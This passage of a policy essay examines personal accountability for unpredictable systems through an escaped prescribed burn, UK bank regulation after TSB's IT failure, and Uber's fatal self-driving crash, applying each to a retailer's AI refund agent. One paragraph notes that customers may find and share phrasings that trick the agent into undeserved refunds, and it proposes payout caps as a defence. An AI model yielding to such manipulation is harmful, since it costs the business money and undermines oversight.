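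The burn boss could reasonably blame some of this on others. A technical reviewer had praised the plan and asked for no changes. His crew's handheld humidity meter also read too high. At 13:00, less than half an hour after he approved the test fire, it showed 22%, while the reviewers calculated 11% from the crew's own temperature readings. At 16:00 it showed 10%, while they calculated 6%.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that the crew followed the plan. The plan required a representative test fire, but the crew lit theirs among light fuels on a ridge. It also required weather readings every half hour once the humidity came close to 12%, but the crew kept taking them hourly. The reviewers thought the danger was already evident after the first large fire outside the boundary, yet the crew kept lighting. A forum could fairly ask the burn boss about each of these, even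 though he could not have foreseen which ember would start the wildfire.

The reviewers also described pressure to go ahead with the burn. A government shutdown, the pandemic and a court order protecting the Mexican spotted owl had delayed the work, and the burn boss and the managers of the forest and district all expected to start catching up. Some of the crew thought the dry conditions increased the risk but accepted the assignment. A burn boss's authority to refuse is less useful if his employer treats a cancelled burn as a failure.

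The recommendations dealt mainly with training, equipment and procedure. The reviewers suggested that other leaders on a burn record whether they agree with the decision to go ahead, and that a senior official approve burns on especially dangerous days. These changes would add checks on the burn boss but leave him in charge.

The New Mexico governor's office complained that nobody involved appeared to have been held to account for "significant mistakes". As after the Kabul strike, the organisation that caused the harm had judged its own conduct. But the Forest Service published its weather readings, calculations and timeline, so the governor could use that evidence to dispute its verdict.

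### The arrest in Oregon

Six months later, a burn boss in Oregon faced a much less sympathetic forum. Levinson (2022), in *Grant County Sheriff arrests US Forest Service employee after prescribed burn jumps*, reported that Sheriff Todd McKinley had arrested Ricky Snodgrass, who was leading a burn in the Malheur National Forest, for reckless burning. The fire had crossed onto a private ranch and burned 20 acres by the sheriff's estimate. As background to the arrest, the Associated Press (2022) described long-running anger over federal land management in eastern Oregon, where armed extremists had occupied a wildlife refuge in 2016.

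In February 2024 a grand jury indicted Snodgrass for a misdemeanour (Bagett, 2024). His lawyers had the case moved to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. The district attorney did not oppose the dismissal, according to Wilson (2024). The judge dismissed the charge on 5 June 2024, more than 19 months after the arrest, so no jury decided whether Snodgrass had been reckless.

The New Mexico fires burned about 17,000 times as much land as the one in Oregon. How much land burned depended heavily on wind and terrain, so the difference doesn't mean the New Mexico burn boss deserved a harsher penalty. *Forest Service 'burn boss' case dismissed* (Heller, 2024) describes the winds in Oregon as unanticipated too. But the contrast between the two cases suggests that what happens to a named person may depend more on who judges her than on how well she prepared. Anyone considering the job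 has reason to ask who would judge them before accepting it.

### Three standards of liability

State law affects private landowners more directly than federal employees. If a rancher burns her pasture and an ember sets fire to her neighbour's barn, whether she pays depends on the state's liability standard. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was, much as keepers of dangerous animals may have to pay for injuries. Under ordinary negligence, she pays only if she failed to take reasonable care, and under gross negligence, only if she showed reckless disregard for her neighbour.

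Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter (2015), in *Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management*, found that ordinary negligence was the most common liability standard and that only five states had a standard resembling strict liability. Florida adopted gross negligence in 1999 for burners who have a certified manager on site, a written plan, and enough people and firebreaks. Those who don't meet these conditions face the ordinary negligence standard. Georgia adopted gross negligence in 2000 but requires only a permit, and an appeal court there suggested that slight diligence was enough.

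Tennessee's legislators considered a similar change in 2012. Days before a Senate hearing, a prescribed burn in Colorado escaped, killing three people and causing $11.3 million in property damage. Opponents of the bill objected that burners would be unaccountable for damage, and its supporters settled for an ordinary negligence standard. But a burner could still be obliged to explain an escaped fire to her neighbours, even if she didn't have to pay for the damage.

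### How the standard changes what people do

The economist Jonathan Yoder set out the landowner's choice in a simple model. Leaving out chance and local conditions, the value of a burn to her is

*v* = *b* − *ρd*(*x*) − *wx*

Here *b* is the benefit to her, *x* is the amount of precaution she takes, *w* is the cost of each unit, and *ρ* is the strictness of the law. The expected damage to others, *d*(*x*), falls as she takes more precautions. Under a stricter law, precautions save her more money, so she takes more of them. But the burn is also worth less to her, so she may decide not to light it. Both responses reduce the number of escapes.

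To see why the second response matters, suppose a burn is worth $1,500 to a rancher and her precautions cost $900. There is a one in 625 chance that the fire escapes and does $500,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $800. If a careful burner owes nothing, she gains $600 and lights the fire. Under strict liability she must pay for any damage to others however careful she was, so she expects to lose $200 and doesn't light it. If the burn would also have spared her neighbours $1,000 in expected wildfire losses, it would have left everyone together $800 better off, but that doesn't change her decision because nobody pays her for the benefit.

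Yoder (2008), in *Liability, regulation, and endogenous risk*, tested the effect of liability law on escaped fires using American records from 1970 to 2002. Stricter laws were associated with fewer and less severe escapes from private land but not from federal land, where state liability law does not directly apply. This difference makes it less likely that the climate or vegetation of the stricter states alone explains the result.

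In an earlier version, *Liability, regulation and endogenous risk* (Yoder 2005), strict liability was associated with 12% fewer escapes from private land and a reduction of over 90% in the total cost of damage and firefighting. These figures are less reliable than they look, because only three of the four strict-liability states the paper lists appear in the fire records, and its "escapes" include fires from burning trash. The 90% reduction comes to about $33,000 a year at the sample's averages but only $93 at its medians, so a few very expensive fires probably have a large effect on the result.

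Wonkka and colleagues compared how much people burned in counties on either side of state borders where one state used gross negligence and the other ordinary negligence. Neighbouring counties have similar weather and vegetation. From 2008 to 2013, permits covered an average of 7.6% of private forest, range and pasture a year in the gross negligence counties, compared with 4.1% across the border. The gap was widest in 2008, at 6.6% versus 1.7%, and narrowed later, perhaps because drought limited burning everywhere.

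This is good evidence that liability affects people's willingness to burn, but Florida and Georgia were the only states in the study with a gross negligence standard. Any other feature of those two states that encourages burning and stops at the border, such as a more helpful forestry agency, would produce the same pattern. The study also measured burning by counting permits, and some landowners with a permit may never have lit a fire.

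Neither study can show whether a lenient standard makes each burn more dangerous, because Yoder had no count of the burns people lit, and Wonkka and colleagues did not count escapes. If landowners burn nearly twice as much land, more fires will escape even if everyone is as careful as before. Yoder warned against concluding from his results that stricter laws are better, because his data did not include the benefits of burning.

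Wonkka and colleagues also found no significant difference in burning between counties that required only a permit and those that required more, such as a written plan or a certified manager. If that holds elsewhere, a state can demand careful preparation without discouraging people from burning, and the fear of paying for an accident may deter them instead.

That fear may be greater than the danger warrants. *Liability and Prescribed Fire* (Weir, Kreuter and colleagues, 2019) argues that the record of escapes does not support the belief that burning is a risky way to manage land. CSG West's *Prescribed burning Overview* (2026), written for western state governments, says that worry about financial ruin can lead managers to miss days when they could burn safely.

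### California's claims fund

California has tried to reduce that worry without leaving the neighbours to bear the loss. The California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *Prescribed Fire Liability Pilot* explains that private insurers did not cover prescribed burns, partly because there were too few private burns to make insuring them good business. The state therefore set up a $20 million fund to cover losses when a burn escapes.

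According to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *SB 926* (2023), the fund covers up to $2 million for a prescribed fire or a cultural burn, such as a Native American tribe's ceremonial burn. The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, must approve the burn plan beforehand, and a qualified burn boss or cultural practitioner must lead the burn.

The neighbour can then recover the cost of the barn from the state, while the burn boss still has to explain her decisions. She might be less careful if the state pays, but the fund's conditions reduce that risk by requiring preparation before the burn. They can't ensure that she chooses a good place for the test fire or stops when the air gets too dry, so somebody still has to examine what she did on the day.

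Oregon's fund, which Jefferson Public Radio (2024) describes as modelled on California's, covers up to $1 million per burn. A Washington bill that CSG West (2026) summarises would allow up to $2 million per claim but exclude criminal or negligent acts. This exclusion would protect the state from paying for carelessness, but a careless burner's neighbour would have to seek compensation from the burner, who may not have the money. A fund meant to protect victims could instead pay them first, then recover the money from a reckless burner.

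Size is the main limit on all these funds. California's $20 million would cover only ten claims of the maximum amount. Divided among the 160 homes that the New Mexico fires destroyed, it would provide $125,000 each and leave nothing for the other 900 structures. The fund is also due to close on 1 January 2028, though a bill before the California Legislature would remove that date. According to LegiScan's *Good Fire Act* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 76 votes to none in May 2026, and it went to Senate committees in June.

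### What carries over to AI agents

The example of the burn boss supports the view that one person can be accountable for an AI agent even if nobody can predict its actions. Nobody can predict exactly how a fire will burn, but it seems fair that she answers for it because she can inspect the plan, test the conditions and refuse to start.

The retailer's head of refunds can prepare in much the same way. Her 300 trial requests are like the test fire, and the staff who review the agent's decisions are like the crew along the boundary. She also needs enough clerks available to take over if she has to switch the agent off.

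She can stop a refund agent more easily than a burn boss can stop a fire. The Las Dispensas fire kept burning after the crew stopped lighting, but the agent makes no more decisions once she cuts off its access. She still cannot recall the emails it has sent.

The case for lenient liability is weaker for the head of refunds than for the rancher. It rests on the benefit that burning brings to people who don't pay for it, whereas most of the benefit from a refund agent goes to the retailer. If strict liability leads the retailer to give up its agent, it can go back to using clerks, but less burning makes forests more dangerous. The retailer can still separate compensation from fault by setting money aside to repay customers promptly while its board questions the head of refunds about the limits she set.

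She also has far less experience to rely on. The Forest Service adds about 4,500 burns to its records every year. By the rule for failures that have not yet occurred, she would need 1,875 error-free trials to bring the upper limit for the agent's error rate down to the Forest Service's 0.16%. If the developer then replaces the underlying model, she may learn little about the new version from those trials. The Forest Service's long record also went out of date in the drought, but its burn bosses still knew a great deal about how fire had behaved before.

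The other large difference from a burn is that some customers will deliberately look for weaknesses in the refund agent. A customer who finds a sentence that gets an undeserved refund can post it online that evening, and thousands of people may be using it by the next morning. The head of refunds therefore needs a daily cap on the agent's total payouts, and someone who will notice if the agent reaches it early in the day.

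## The bank executive who answers personally for a technology failure

Bank executives answer for computer systems that they did not write and often do not fully understand, so they resemble the head of refunds more than a commander or a burn boss does. UK regulators can fine a named executive when such a system fails, but they have to show that the executive did not take reasonable steps.

Two regulators run this scheme, which is called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, monitors whether banks and insurers are sound.

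### From the 2008 crisis to reasonable steps

The British government rescued several banks in the 2008 crisis, but regulators punished hardly any of the people who had run them. By early 2013, the only executive they had fined at HBOS, one of the rescued banks, was Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending. A parliamentary commission reported that year that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wanted each important responsibility in a bank to belong to a named person, so that neither excuse would work.

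Parliament's original 2013 law went further. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge of the part of the business where it happened would be guilty of misconduct unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government abandoned this presumption in 2015, and Parliament replaced it in 2016, before it took effect. The regulator now has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

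The change matters most when records are missing. A manager who could not document her precautions would probably have lost under the abandoned rule, but now the regulator would probably lose.

The regime began in March 2016. Frost's *FCA and Treasury consult on senior managers regime reform* lists its three parts: the rules for senior managers, a certification scheme for other staff, and a set of conduct rules. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that records what she answers for. Firms must also assign certain duties to someone, and the Bank of England's example is complying with its outsourcing rules. One conduct rule requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business meets regulatory requirements.

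A manager can go to prison only in extreme cases. The 2013 law made it a crime to make a decision that causes a bank to fail, but only if the manager knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below a reasonable standard. This test resembles the one for gross negligence in Florida's fire law.

### TSB's move to a new computer system

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer system under a contract that allowed this until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a British version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new version with help from 85 other suppliers.

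TSB decided to move most of its services in a single weekend, after which it could not go back. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank, TSB admitted that its first target date, in November 2017, had been "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". When TSB saw it would miss that date, it publicly promised to move in early 2018. Its board did not approve a new plan until almost a month after that promise. Work soon fell behind that plan too, and tests that should have followed one another ran at the same time.

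TSB switched over on Sunday 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not get at their money. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the first two days. On Sunday evening some customers logged in and saw other people's accounts, usually relatives', so TSB shut down internet and mobile banking for seven hours. On Monday only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of the payments attempted there failed. Callers who reached the automated phone system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. People then went to the branches, where the counter software was crashing.

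The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully return to normal until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA also fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England.

The decision to test only one of the new system's two data centres looks especially damaging. The centres ran together so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the weeks before the move its IT department accepted a suggestion from SABIS to test just one. The department regarded the decision as purely technical and neither recorded it nor told the board. The FCA thinks the full test would probably have exposed a configuration fault that later kept customers out of internet and mobile banking.

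### The steps that Abarca did not take

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move, and he was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would leave the bank's systems unstable and its customers badly served. So the bank had described this kind of failure beforehand and named the person meant to guard against it, though nobody knew how likely it was or which component would fail.

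In April 2023 the PRA fined him for breaking the conduct rule on reasonable steps. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca sets out his failings:

- He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job, even after problems with every group of services that had moved early.
- He did not obtain enough evidence that SABIS and its most important suppliers had finished their preparations, or that SABIS was managing those suppliers properly.
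- He relied too heavily on SABIS's written assurance without investigating or challenging it, and did not consider the risks of the arrangement as a whole.

SABIS gave the written assurance in a letter of 5 April 2018. It had asked its four critical suppliers only the day before to confirm that they were ready, and three had already done so. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". Most of the suppliers that confirmed also mentioned unfinished work. The PRA described these assurances as, to some extent, statements of good intention rather than of fact.

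Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he told the board that SABIS was prepared and said, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memorandum recommending the move was 972 pages long, but the directors' papers did not include the letter, so they could not judge for themselves whether the confirmation was reliable.

The PRA found that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it did not say that he should have predicted the configuration fault. His listed failings do not include the decision to test only one data centre, even though his own department made it.

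This makes the link between his conduct and the harm rather weak. The PRA says his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it does not show that a better letter would have revealed the fault. SABIS could have finished every outstanding test and still missed a problem that appeared only when both data centres ran together. But a chief information officer who had asked exactly what the tests covered might have learned about the gap.

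Luck also affected the penalty. The PRA set it at £116,600, 15% of Abarca's income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It chose 15% partly because of the number of customers affected and the eight months of disruption. If the data centres had worked, he probably would not have been fined for relying on the same letter. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's account of what he should have done.

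### The same standard for the head of refunds

TSB compensated its customers itself, and Abarca's fine was about a tenth of one year's income. A retailer could likewise repay its own customers and penalise the head of refunds only if she was careless. If she had taken care, she would not be penalised for a month when the agent performed badly, but she could be penalised for carelessness even when nothing went wrong. This removes much of the unfairness behind the objection to a single accountable person, because she does not have to guarantee what the agent will do.

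She would have to question the developer's assurances, as Abarca should have questioned SABIS's. If the developer tells her that its model is ready for customer service, she should ask which tests it has finished, on which version, and whether the model had access to email and payments during those tests. She should ask again after any early problems and whenever the developer replaces the model.

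Her own trials need the same scrutiny. TSB audited the services that had moved early, but the FCA found that the audit did not make clear how much simpler those services were than the ones still to move. Her 300 old requests may also have been easier than the live ones.

How much the head of refunds has to prepare should also depend on whether she can undo a mistake. TSB expected "bumps in the road" and had enough phone staff for a 50% increase in calls. It later said it would not have gone ahead if it had thought a failure on this scale possible. The FCA replied that a bank that could not undo the change should have prepared more. The head of refunds can return the work to her clerks the same afternoon, so she can reasonably accept more uncertainty about the agent.

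The comparison also depends on how much authority the head of refunds has. Abarca had played a key part in postponing the first date, so he could have pressed for another delay. If the retailer's chief executive has fixed the launch date and the head of refunds cannot move it, she can fairly answer for the warnings she gave but not for the launch. Abarca also did not act alone. The board and its sub-committee approved the move, another senior manager shared the outsourcing duties, and each department head had to vouch for their department's readiness.

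Records are the other condition. The PRA could examine Abarca's reliance on the letter because TSB had stored it in an electronic archive with the other evidence of readiness. The decision to test one data centre left no such record, which may partly explain why it is not among his failings. With an AI agent, the developer may hold some of the logs and may have retired the model by the time anyone investigates. The regulator has to prove the failure, so missing evidence could benefit the manager. A sensible rule would make keeping the records one of the reasonable steps.

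Even with good records, the regulator took almost five years after TSB's failed IT migration to fine Abarca. An ordinary retailer that names an owner for its AI agent usually has no regulator with the staff and patience for such a long investigation.

### Few fines and a lot of paper

Critics point out that regulators have seldom punished anyone under the regime. Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began, and Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* describes it as the PRA's first action for breach of the senior manager conduct rules. In the best-known earlier case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own conduct and had little to do with answering for a system.

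There were more investigations than fines. Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, reported that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and expected more fines within two years. The small number of fines is hard to interpret, because managers may be taking more care, or regulators may find it difficult to prove that they are not.

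TSB gives some support to the other criticism, that managers protect themselves by producing documents. Its executives filled in a large grid of questions about readiness and stored the evidence for their answers. Each signed an attestation, and these were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The bank still moved 5.2 million customers to data centres it had not tested together.

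But the PRA fined Abarca because he had relied on a document without checking its basis. A manager who reads the decision carefully will learn that a signed assurance does not protect her, but she may respond by asking for a longer one instead of checking its basis. Nearly all the firms surveyed in a 2020 PRA evaluation said that the regime had improved behaviour, though this is fairly weak evidence because they were answering their own regulator.

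Firms have also complained about the cost. In July 2025 the FCA proposed changes to "reduce the burden on firms", Frost reported. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the reforms will give firms more flexibility but keep strong standards of accountability.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

In October 2025, MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the regulators who would answer for AI that changes as it learns. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, replied that "somebody is on the hook" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). That person might be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit that uses the system. Geale did not think banks needed a new senior post for AI, and he told the MPs that "I did not understand it" would be no defence.

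Many managers might need that defence. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the same hearing that only 34% of managers in a joint survey by the Bank and the FCA felt they fully understood the models they used. Chris Coghlan, one of the MPs, had audited models of complex debt securities for an investment bank in 2007. He said he "didn't have a clue" what was in them, and doubted that anyone at the bank did except the mathematicians who built them.

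Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a more workable standard. He said that nobody fully understands what goes on inside AI models, and that firms need to understand a model better when the risk is higher, so a trading agent requires far more understanding than a research assistant. He suggested limiting the model, testing it for surprises and considering whether it has a kill switch. Geale's wording is consistent with this, since he said that managers should understand either what they are deploying or what they are trying to achieve. A bank executive could meet that standard without being able to explain a particular decision.

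Geale said the FCA's supervisors would look at complaints and results, and expect the firm to trace the cause if these were bad. They would not inspect individual models or notice a rogue piece of data. This approach should work for wrongly refused refunds, because the customers will complain, but it is less suited to a leak of customer records, which the victims may not discover for months. The FCA had already acted against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its algorithm, but Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate.

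The regulators took the same position on AI agents. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025) reported that, as banks began trials, the FCA's Jessica Rusu expected to use the regime to hold bosses responsible. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, asked regulators not to add rules or guidance prematurely.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough. It recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England denied they were waiting to see what happened and replied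 that existing rules already applied.

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, partly supported both sides. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the review found the existing framework sound but under strain. CMS's *The Mills Review* adds that respondents wanted no new AI-specific rules, but that it remained unclear what "reasonable steps" would mean for AI.

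The difficulty grows when several systems contribute to one decision. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes a recommendation that the FCA clarify how the regime applies in such cases. Suppose a bank's lending agent rejects a customer because another department's agent has wrongly marked her as a fraud risk. The head of lending may have tested her own agent thoroughly, and the head of fraud may not know that anyone uses his agent's scores to refuse loans. Each could show that they took reasonable steps within their own department. The bank needs to make one of them responsible for the connection between the two agents, as TSB made Abarca responsible for SABIS.

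In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, but the lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week that they did little to clarify what it expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In November it set out its approach to AI agents, addressing technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. That confirms who answers for a bank's agent, but the case against Abarca is still more useful to a manager deciding whether to rely on a developer's assurances.

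## The test driver convicted after Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian

Abarca helped decide when TSB would move its customers, so it was fair to question him about that decision. Rafaela Vasquez had no comparable say at Uber. Her job, which paid $20 to $24 an hour, was to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving test car and take over if it made a mistake. On 18 March 2018 her car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez over her death.

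### The last six seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 10 p.m. and away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to show how its software classified Herzberg as she crossed:

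| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
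| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg until the crash. But it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared, even as she walked across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's driving instructors used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers.

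When the system finally predicted a collision, it waited one second while it checked the danger and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars swerve or brake violently. The system did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Vasquez therefore heard the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

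If the car had braked without losing that second, it might have stopped before reaching Herzberg, or hit her much more slowly. According to the police, it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Based on its recorded speeds, it was about 73 feet from her when the system predicted the collision, but the brakes would have taken a moment to reach full force.

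The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But British researchers who recreated the crash on a test track found that a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

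A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. Her personal phone was streaming a television talent show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

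According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023), her lawyers later argued that she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, her employer's messages were part of the distraction. But she had told the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the car's tablet, which recorded no such use.

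### What Uber had decided before the crash

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes managers demanding that operators "crush miles", and quotes Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators, as saying his colleagues were "very uneasy" about having them work alone.

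Uber had other warnings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos. It fired nine of them and retrained the rest. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives and lawyers by email to put a second person back in every car.

The group that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never watched a video of her at work. She had received a bonus for her performance in late 2017.

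The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". Uber knew that its software made mistakes, that people cross roads where they shouldn't and that its operators looked at their phones. Nobody could have known that all three would coincide on that road on that night. At worst, Uber also couldn't have known how often they would coincide, but it could have reduced the danger without predicting the particular crash.

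When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg. With that camera, a supervisor might have called her in before the second lap.

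### From the crash to the guilty plea

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons. Since the conflict concerned only Uber, she sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

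In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which could have meant four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that, once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

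Like Abarca's settlement, the plea meant that neither side's account was tested at trial. It is also weak evidence of what Vasquez thought of her own conduct, because she may have pleaded guilty to avoid prison. *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (newmobility.news, 2023) reports that Vasquez, a transgender woman, feared being assaulted if she were sent to a men's prison.

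Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after she died, and later with her parents and son. It lost permission to test in Arizona and laid off its staff in Tempe. But its self-driving division received a $1 billion investment about a month after prosecutors announced that they would not charge the company. A manager in that division had phoned the police to warn that Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

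Uber did explain itself to one forum, the NTSB. It shared its data, answered questions and changed its practices, and an investigator praised its cooperation. The NTSB does not assign fault, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for a company to be frank. Vasquez also gave the NTSB an interview, but the police were investigating her for manslaughter, so she had reason to be careful about what she said. According to Wired, she stopped seeing her therapist in case a court demanded the therapist's evidence. The threat of prison may make people more careful, but it also makes them less likely to explain fully what happened.

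### A rule she could keep and a task she could not

There is a good case for holding Vasquez accountable. She had completed three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. She could take control at any moment by touching the wheel or the brake. Uber employed her to deal with the software's faults, so they don't excuse her. The danger was familiar to operators, who told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Some of her colleagues judged her more harshly than the prosecutor did. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for photographing a plane's vapour trail from his car, told Wired that what Vasquez did went far beyond his own lapse.

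The first argument against holding Vasquez accountable is that her job was to watch for rare failures in a machine that usually works. Decades of research have found that people are bad at this and get worse as the machine improves. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and on the night of the crash the car prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds. Google had the same problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving cars on condition that they watched the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

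In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accuses the NTSB of inconsistency. The agency's analysis describes a loss of attention that Green considers inevitable after so many uneventful trips, but the agency names Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Green thinks "automation complacency" is a misleading term because it implies that the fault lies in the driver's mind.

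Green is right about the job, but he is wrong if he means to excuse Vasquez's use of her phone. Uber required her to leave her phone alone and to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened. Anyone can do the first by locking the phone in the boot before setting off, and a driver who starts a television show instead has neglected a duty. But even a conscientious driver will sometimes fail to stay alert for that long, and it is unfair to blame her for failing at something people cannot reliably do.

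The two are partly connected, because boredom makes a phone more tempting. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. He and Beltran both said they would not have taken their photos if a second person had been in the car. This reduces the blame Vasquez deserves but doesn't remove it, because a person who finds a rule hard to follow can still take steps to follow it.

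If Vasquez had left both phones at home and been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped into the road, the car would have made the same errors and Herzberg would probably still have died. But prosecutors would have had no record of a television show and might not have charged anyone. Punishing Vasquez for the phone would do nothing to prevent a death like that, which only Uber could have prevented, by changing the car or the driver's job.

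The retailer could easily create a job like the test driver's. If a clerk checks 100 of the refund agent's decisions a day and the agent gets 0.2% wrong, she will see about one mistake a week. After a few months she will probably approve most decisions without reading them carefully. It would be unfair to hold her accountable for every mistake she misses, but the head of refunds can fairly be held accountable for relying on her. The head of refunds could add a few known mistakes to the clerk's queue each day to find out how many she catches, or send her only the decisions most likely to be wrong.

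### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system over which she had little control. By absorbing the blame, she protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and ran it.

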